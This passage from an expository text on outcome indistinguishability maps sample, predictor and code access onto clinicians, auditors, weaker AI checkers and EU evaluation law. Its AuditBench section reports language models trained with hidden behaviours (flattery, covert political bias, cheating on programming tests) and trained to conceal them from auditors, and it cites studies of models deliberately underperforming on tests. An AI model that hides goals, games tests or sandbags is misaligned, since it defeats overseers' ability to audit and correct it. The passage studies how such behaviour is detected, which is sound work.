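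Seeing p\* makes almost no difference for distinguishers with what Dwork and colleagues call the valid-model property. A distinguisher has this property if there is a fixed value q such that, for every predictor, it answers 1 at a rate within ε of q when it reads the predictor's scores and outcomes drawn from that predictor. Tests that rarely fail a true forecaster have it, with q = 1. The distinguisher from Proposition 3.2 doesn't, because it always answers 1 when a predictor's scores are all 0 or 1, but only half the time when they are all 1/2.

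Proposition 3.4 says that, for a class with the valid-model property, sample-access outcome indistinguishability and prediction indistinguishability are equivalent up to a factor of three in the tolerance. The proof compares how often a distinguisher answers 1 in three situations:

- **a:** real outcomes with the predictor's scores;
- **b:** simulated outcomes with the predictor's scores;
- **c:** real outcomes with Nature's probabilities.

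The scores in b and c are the ones that generated the outcomes, so both rates lie within ε of q and differ by at most 2ε. Outcome indistinguishability limits the gap between a and b, and prediction indistinguishability limits the gap between a and c. If either gap is at most ε, the other is at most 3ε.

For example, a distinguisher that answers 0 only when a score of 0 or 1 turns out wrong will always answer 1 when the scores are the true probabilities. With the always-certain predictor for fair-coin patients, it answers 1 half the time on real outcomes, so its advantage is 1/2 under either definition. The same equivalence holds for distinguishers that read many cases at once, as calibration tests do. A tester who uses only tests that true forecasters rarely fail would therefore gain almost nothing from seeing Nature's probabilities.

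## Which level fits a human or a weaker model that checks a predictor

The forecasting theorems put no limit on a tester's computing power, so the results depended largely on which forecasts she could see. Real checkers also have limited time, computing power and data. In outcome indistinguishability, the access level determines what information a distinguisher receives, and the class A determines what it can do with that information. We need to know both to place a doctor, an auditor or a small language model among the four levels.

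### What a checker receives and what it can use

Suppose a hospital gives two reviewers its survival program, a circuit with a million gates and a 5.5-megabyte description. One reviewer loads it onto a laptop and can compute any patient's score immediately. The other gets it on paper and, at one gate per second, would need twelve days of nonstop work to compute a single patient's score. Both have code access, but the second would learn more if a colleague told him a few scores. He has the same limitation as the small code reader that could not run the program and so did worse than a single gate with sample access.

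A checker can also have a lot of ability but little access. For example, a national statistics office may own a computing centre but receive only patient files and outcomes. It may still find more errors than a doctor who sees every score, because it can test thousands of groups on millions of records.

| Checker | What it receives | Nearest level | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with case files | Files and outcomes | No access | The groups she thinks of comparing |
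| Clinician who uses the score | File, score and, later, the outcome | Sample access | Few patients and late outcomes |
| Auditor with a test account | The same, plus answers to queries | Predictor access | The number of queries |
| Reviewer with the program | The full description | Code access | Whether her tools can process it |
| Weaker model with logs | Past inputs and answers | Sample access at most | Missing probabilities and outcomes |
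| Weaker model with queries | Answers to its own questions | Predictor access | The number of queries, and skill in choosing them |
| Weaker model with the weights | The full description | Code access | Too little computing power to run it |

A log gives sample access only if it contains the probabilities and someone later adds the outcomes. Last month's log of the survival program's scores has no outcomes yet, so nobody can compare real outcomes with simulated ones.

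### A clinician with a case and its score

Sample access fits a clinician who studied the program on a training course and now sees only a patient and her score. The lunchtime result covers her preparation, since a sample-access distinguisher can have her notes from the course built in. But a builder who wants to guard against every possible set of notes needs more data. In the earlier example with a million distinguishers, each check took about 115,000 records with outcomes. If each distinguisher may also have 1,000 bits of notes built in, the same formula gives 3.6 million records per check.

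The clinician matches a distinguisher less well on outcomes, because a distinguisher always receives one, while she has to wait five years to learn whether her patient survived. If she thinks today that a score of 40% is too low, she is making her own prediction. Under the definition, her objection counts against the program only if real outcomes later support it.

She also sees too few patients. Suppose she treats 500 a year and 1% of them belong to some group. She then sees five members a year, and needs 20 years to see the 100 or so it takes to notice a gap of 0.1. Checking ten scores separately within the group would take 200 years. A hospital that pools the records of 40 such clinicians needs six months for the first check and five years for the second. Sample access therefore fits a hospital's records department better than any one of its doctors.

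### Asking "what if"

Predictor access fits a checker who asks about the case at hand, such as what the score would be if the patient had never smoked. The lunchtime result doesn't cover such questions, because they depend on the patient. Dwork and colleagues consider predictor access the least that auditors should have.

Queries may not be enough, because an auditor who only samples a model's answers can't efficiently cover its vast range of possible inputs, so her results depend on which questions she tries (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). This is a serious problem for someone looking for an unknown failure anywhere in the model, but a smaller one for someone who starts from a real case. If a case file holds 30 yes-or-no facts, 30 other files differ from it in one fact and 435 differ in two, so 465 queries cover all of them.

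An answer to a "what if" question doesn't show that the program is wrong. Suppose the program predicts 40% for a smoker and 60% after the auditor changes her file to say she doesn't smoke. Nature's probabilities for the two files may differ by just as much. To gain an advantage, the auditor has to connect the answers with outcomes, as the distinguishers for clique counts did when they used the answers to calculate what the outcome should be.

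She may still object to the difference, for example if the fact she changed was the patient's race, but her audit then has a different aim. Dwork and colleagues distinguish fairness tests that Nature always passes, such as multicalibration, from tests that Nature can fail, such as a demand for equal rates across groups. Auditors need queries for both kinds of test, but the theorem separating sample access from predictor access applies only to the first kind.

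The answer to a query also has to be a probability. Many language models return text, and one that answers "she will survive" or "she will die" at random, according to its probabilities, gives the auditor a simulated outcome instead of a score. By asking the same question 10,000 times, the auditor could estimate the probability to within one percentage point 95% of the time, so a million questions would be enough to learn about a hundred scores.

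### Reading the program with tools

Code access fits a checker whose tools can process the whole program. A neural network's program consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the source code that uses them to calculate scores. A reviewer who receives only the source code has less than code access as defined, and she can't answer any query herself because the scores also depend on the weights.

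AI auditors use different terms for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and analysing outputs) from white-box access, which includes the weights, the architecture and the network's internal activity. These correspond roughly to predictor access and code access. It also lists "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and the developer's own test results, which has no separate level among the four.

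Grey-box access has no fixed place in the hierarchy because the term has different meanings. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as its log-probabilities, and permission to train it further on the evaluator's own data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having a deployed system's logs, prompts and records of actions but not its weights. The typical holder is a company that uses another firm's model, and it can usually query the model too, which gives it predictor access. But an investigator who receives only the company's logs after an incident has sample access at best, which is less than an outsider has with black-box access, since the outsider can still query the model.

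*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers can often only query a model, while a company's internal teams may see its internals and training. Some companies publish their models' weights, which gives code access to anyone with enough hardware. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access to the most advanced systems is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to an application programming interface (API), through which other software can send queries. So outside auditors often get the minimum access that Dwork and colleagues recommend, but the developer can withdraw it.

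### A weaker model as the checker

A weaker model can usually query a stronger one, because the stronger model's computers do the computation. But with the universal circuits described earlier, evaluating a predictor with S gates from its description takes more than S gates, and a weaker checker may have far fewer. The description can also be far too long for a language model to read as text. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion published weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

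This is also the setting where access matters most, because a checker much smaller than the predictor cannot compute the scores itself. Predictor access therefore usually describes a weaker model's situation better than code access does, even when the model has the weights.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator indirectly run any process on a model without copying its parameters. With this access, a weaker model could make up for its lack of computing power by writing an analysis, having the developer's machines run it on the weights, and reading the result. The distinguisher is then the weaker model together with those machines, so its size s must include both. The result must also be short and clear enough for the weaker model to use.

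### An experiment with different kinds of access

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave the same auditor different tools and measured how much each one helped. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

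The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run it questioned one of the 56 models and then named ten behaviours that the model might have. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, so each set's success rate comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
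|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts written by a helper model, in the best version | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. A helper model wrote many different prompts, the target model completed them, and the agent read the results. The three versions of this tool succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. They need more than a chat window because the auditor has to send the model raw text or write the beginning of its answer.

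The tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from documents and with the weaker method against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained from conversations with the same method, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

A distinguisher can ignore extra access, but the agent did not always do so when it should have. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The agent also failed to make good use of other tools. It had a tool for completing raw text but never called it in two thirds of the runs. Another tool showed that one model's internal activity involved the input and output formats of programming competitions.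 This was a good clue, because the model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, the gap between having access and being able to use it. Dwork and colleagues' definition doesn't show this gap, because the definition depends on whether any distinguisher in the class succeeds, and a real checker is only one of them.

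The experiment has limited relevance to predictors of outcomes. It tested for hidden behaviours, so it had no Nature and no real outcomes to compare with simulated ones. A run also counted as a success if one guess in ten was right, which makes the differences between tools more informative than the success rates. Haiku 4.5 is newer than the model it audited and probably more capable, so the results don't show how a weaker checker would do.

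Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and others in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. They also cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

In a more recent experiment that is closer to the medical setting, researchers planted a bias about race, gender or age in clinical models and asked an auditing agent to find it (*How to train your model organism*, 2026). The agent found race most easily and age least easily. Its success with black-box tools was strongly correlated, at 0.79, with how often the model stated its bias. A survival program that returns only a number can't state a bias, so its auditor would have to rely on queries and outcomes.

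### What European law lets evaluators see

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives one group of checkers a legal right to request access. The EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to investigate risks on a European scale. It may also do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents and information it has collected are not enough. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a provider that refuses.

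An API gives predictor access. Source code, as we saw, doesn't give code access to a neural network unless the weights come with it, and the article doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, does. Its list of what the Commission may request includes:

- queries through an API;
- the source code and the weights;
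- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

An evaluator may be given any access that the provider's own employees have, including code access. An evaluator who can use the provider's infrastructure doesn't need a computer large enough to run the model. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, which in our terms means it can ask for a large enough number of queries, q.

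The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The reason given in the regulation is the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Switching off logging also protects an assumption behind predictor access. In the definition, p is a fixed function that returns the same answer whoever asks, but a provider who could watch the queries might adjust the answers.

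Under these powers, access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so an evaluator may not always receive the weights. Article 92 covers only general-purpose models, and only evaluations by the AI Office and experts who work for the Commission, so it gives a medical board no right to inspect a hospital's survival program.

### Facts that are not in the file

None of the four levels covers a checker who knows something about the patient that the predictor was never given. Dwork and colleagues state that distinguishers, like predictors, see only the patient's file. Access to the predictor's code doesn't change this. For example, if a nurse has watched a patient struggle to cross the room, no distinguisher at any level can use that observation unless someone has recorded it in the file.

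Suppose 100 patients have identical files and 50 of them survive. A predictor that gives each patient a 50% chance is exactly right for this file, so no distinguisher of any size has an advantage. The nurse knows that 60 of the patients can walk unaided. Of these, 42 survive, compared with 8 of the other 40. If the files also record who can walk unaided, a distinguisher can answer 1 for patients who can and who survived. It answers 1 on 42% of real cases and 30% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.12, so the predictor that was perfect for the old files now fails at ε = 0.1.

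Dwork and colleagues describe how a builder can respond. She adds the new fact to every file, collects new records with outcomes, lets the distinguishers read the longer files, and runs the construction again, starting from the old predictor instead of from 1/2. Dwork and colleagues point out that a person may easily add a fact that no feasible computation on the old file could replace. For example, asking a patient to walk across a room takes a minute.

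They also argue that this can't go on forever, because each addition that exposes a substantial error leads to corrections and the number of corrections is limited. The Brier score makes the limit easy to see. The average squared distance from p\* isn't a good measure here because p\* changes when the files get longer. In the nurse's example, the true probabilities go from 50% for everyone to 70% and 20%. The unchanged predictor keeps the same Brier score, but its average squared distance from p\* rises from 0 to 0.06.

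Corrections lower the Brier score as before, so the earlier limit of 33 corrections for ε = 0.1 holds over the whole history of a predictor that starts at 1/2 for everyone, no matter how many facts people add to the files. This assumes that the population stays the same, which a hospital can't expect over decades.

### Do doctors know more than the score?

Researchers can use data to test whether human checkers have such knowledge. Comparing a doctor's accuracy with a program's is not enough, because a doctor can have valuable extra information and still make worse predictions overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that avoids this problem and applies it to emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

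Guidelines recommend assessing these patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which depends on nine facts: two blood values, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had at least one of these outcomes.

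| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Doctors are cautious, and a simple cut-off on the score does about as well or better. The test therefore looks only at patients whom the score can't tell apart. It works as follows:

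1. Find pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts.
2. In each pair, swap the two doctors' decisions with probability 1/2, and count the mistakes in the new data.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If two patients match on the nine facts and the doctors knew nothing else relevant, it shouldn't matter which of them got which decision. In 956 of 1,000 pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference to the number of mistakes, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the remaining 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other one home. In the other two, they did the opposite. The chance of a split at least this favourable from tossing a coin 44 times is about one in 18 billion.

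Swapping the decisions in all 1,000 pairs would add 80 mistakes among 2,000 patients, or 0.04 per patient. Suppose a predictor gives the correct frequency for each combination of the nine facts. Its simulated outcomes are no more closely related to the decision of a patient's own doctor than to the decision of the doctor who saw her identical twin in the data. A distinguisher that saw the decision and answered 1 when it matched the outcome would therefore have an advantage of about 0.04 over that predictor. The evidence that doctors know more is very strong, but the amount they add is modest.

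The doctors may have used facts that are easy to record. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding worse but aren't included in the score. The result shows that no program limited to the nine facts can capture what the doctors know, but it leaves open whether a program with the full medical record could.

Admission decisions may also have influenced outcomes. Only admitted patients can receive urgent hospital treatment, so admission could make a "bad outcome" more likely and the doctors' predictions look better than they were. The researchers reply that they counted patients who were sent home and came back, and that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

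### Skill that the class of programs lacks

A person can also see more than a program in the same file. She is then a distinguisher outside the class A, though a richer class could include her. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to find such cases. The method uses multicalibration to find sets of patients within which no program in a chosen class has predictions that vary noticeably with the outcome. The paper calls these sets indistinguishable for that class. The method then tests whether a human expert's judgement still helps predict the outcome within each set.

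The test used 500 chest X-rays and eight leading programs that look for a collapsed lung. Three radiologists judged the same images, and the majority vote of five other radiologists counted as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well. But in one set of 148 patients (29.6% of the 500), all eight programs reported a collapsed lung for every patient. The three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the healthy patients in this set.

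The radiologists also missed some of the patients who had a collapsed lung. The published percentages fit 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The programs were therefore correct for 106 of the 148 patients, and the radiologists for 107, 97 and 107. If we count only correct answers, the radiologists add almost nothing here.

Their judgement still improves the probabilities. A predictor that can't tell the 148 patients apart should give each of them a 72% probability of being sick. Of the 113 patients the first radiologist called sick, 89 were (79%). Of the 35 she cleared, 17 were sick (49%). Using these two rates as the predictions lowers the Brier score within this set from 0.203 to 0.187. A theorem in the paper guarantees a reduction of at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, minus a small term for how imperfectly the set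 meets the definition. Without that term, the guaranteed reduction here is 0.012, and the actual reduction is 0.016.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so this extra signal came from their skill in reading them. But other radiologists decided what counted as the truth, so part of the signal may come from reading habits that radiologists share.

A second study in the paper does not separate people's skill from outside information. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The programs received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and the spread of their ages. Alur and colleagues built a predictor that is close to multicalibrated for all decision trees with up to five levels. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Among photographs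 to which the predictor gave similar scores, people's guesses were still somewhat related to the results. The people may have noticed something that the 33 features leave out, or combined the features in a way that no small tree can.

Checkers who disagree with a program may also ignore it in some cases, and a builder can plan for this. The paper gives the example of one doctor who ignores the program's advice for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. Each needs a program that is accurate for the remaining patients. If doctors could ignore the program in any pattern, only p\* would serve all of them, just as only predictors close to p\* pass when the class contains every subset distinguisher. But if every doctor's rule for when to ignore the program belongs to a known class of simple rules, the builder can include those rules in the multicalibration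 requirement.

Within each indistinguishable set, the average outcome is then nearly as accurate a prediction as any program in the class can make for the patients on whom a given doctor follows the prediction. The excess squared error is at most 6α divided by the share of the set for which she follows it, where α measures how far the set is from being indistinguishable. With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 for a doctor who follows the prediction 60% of the time and 0.06 for one who follows it 10% of the time. A doctor's rule for when to follow the prediction has to depend on facts in the file, so the guarantee doesn't cover a doctor who overrides it because of something her patient told her.
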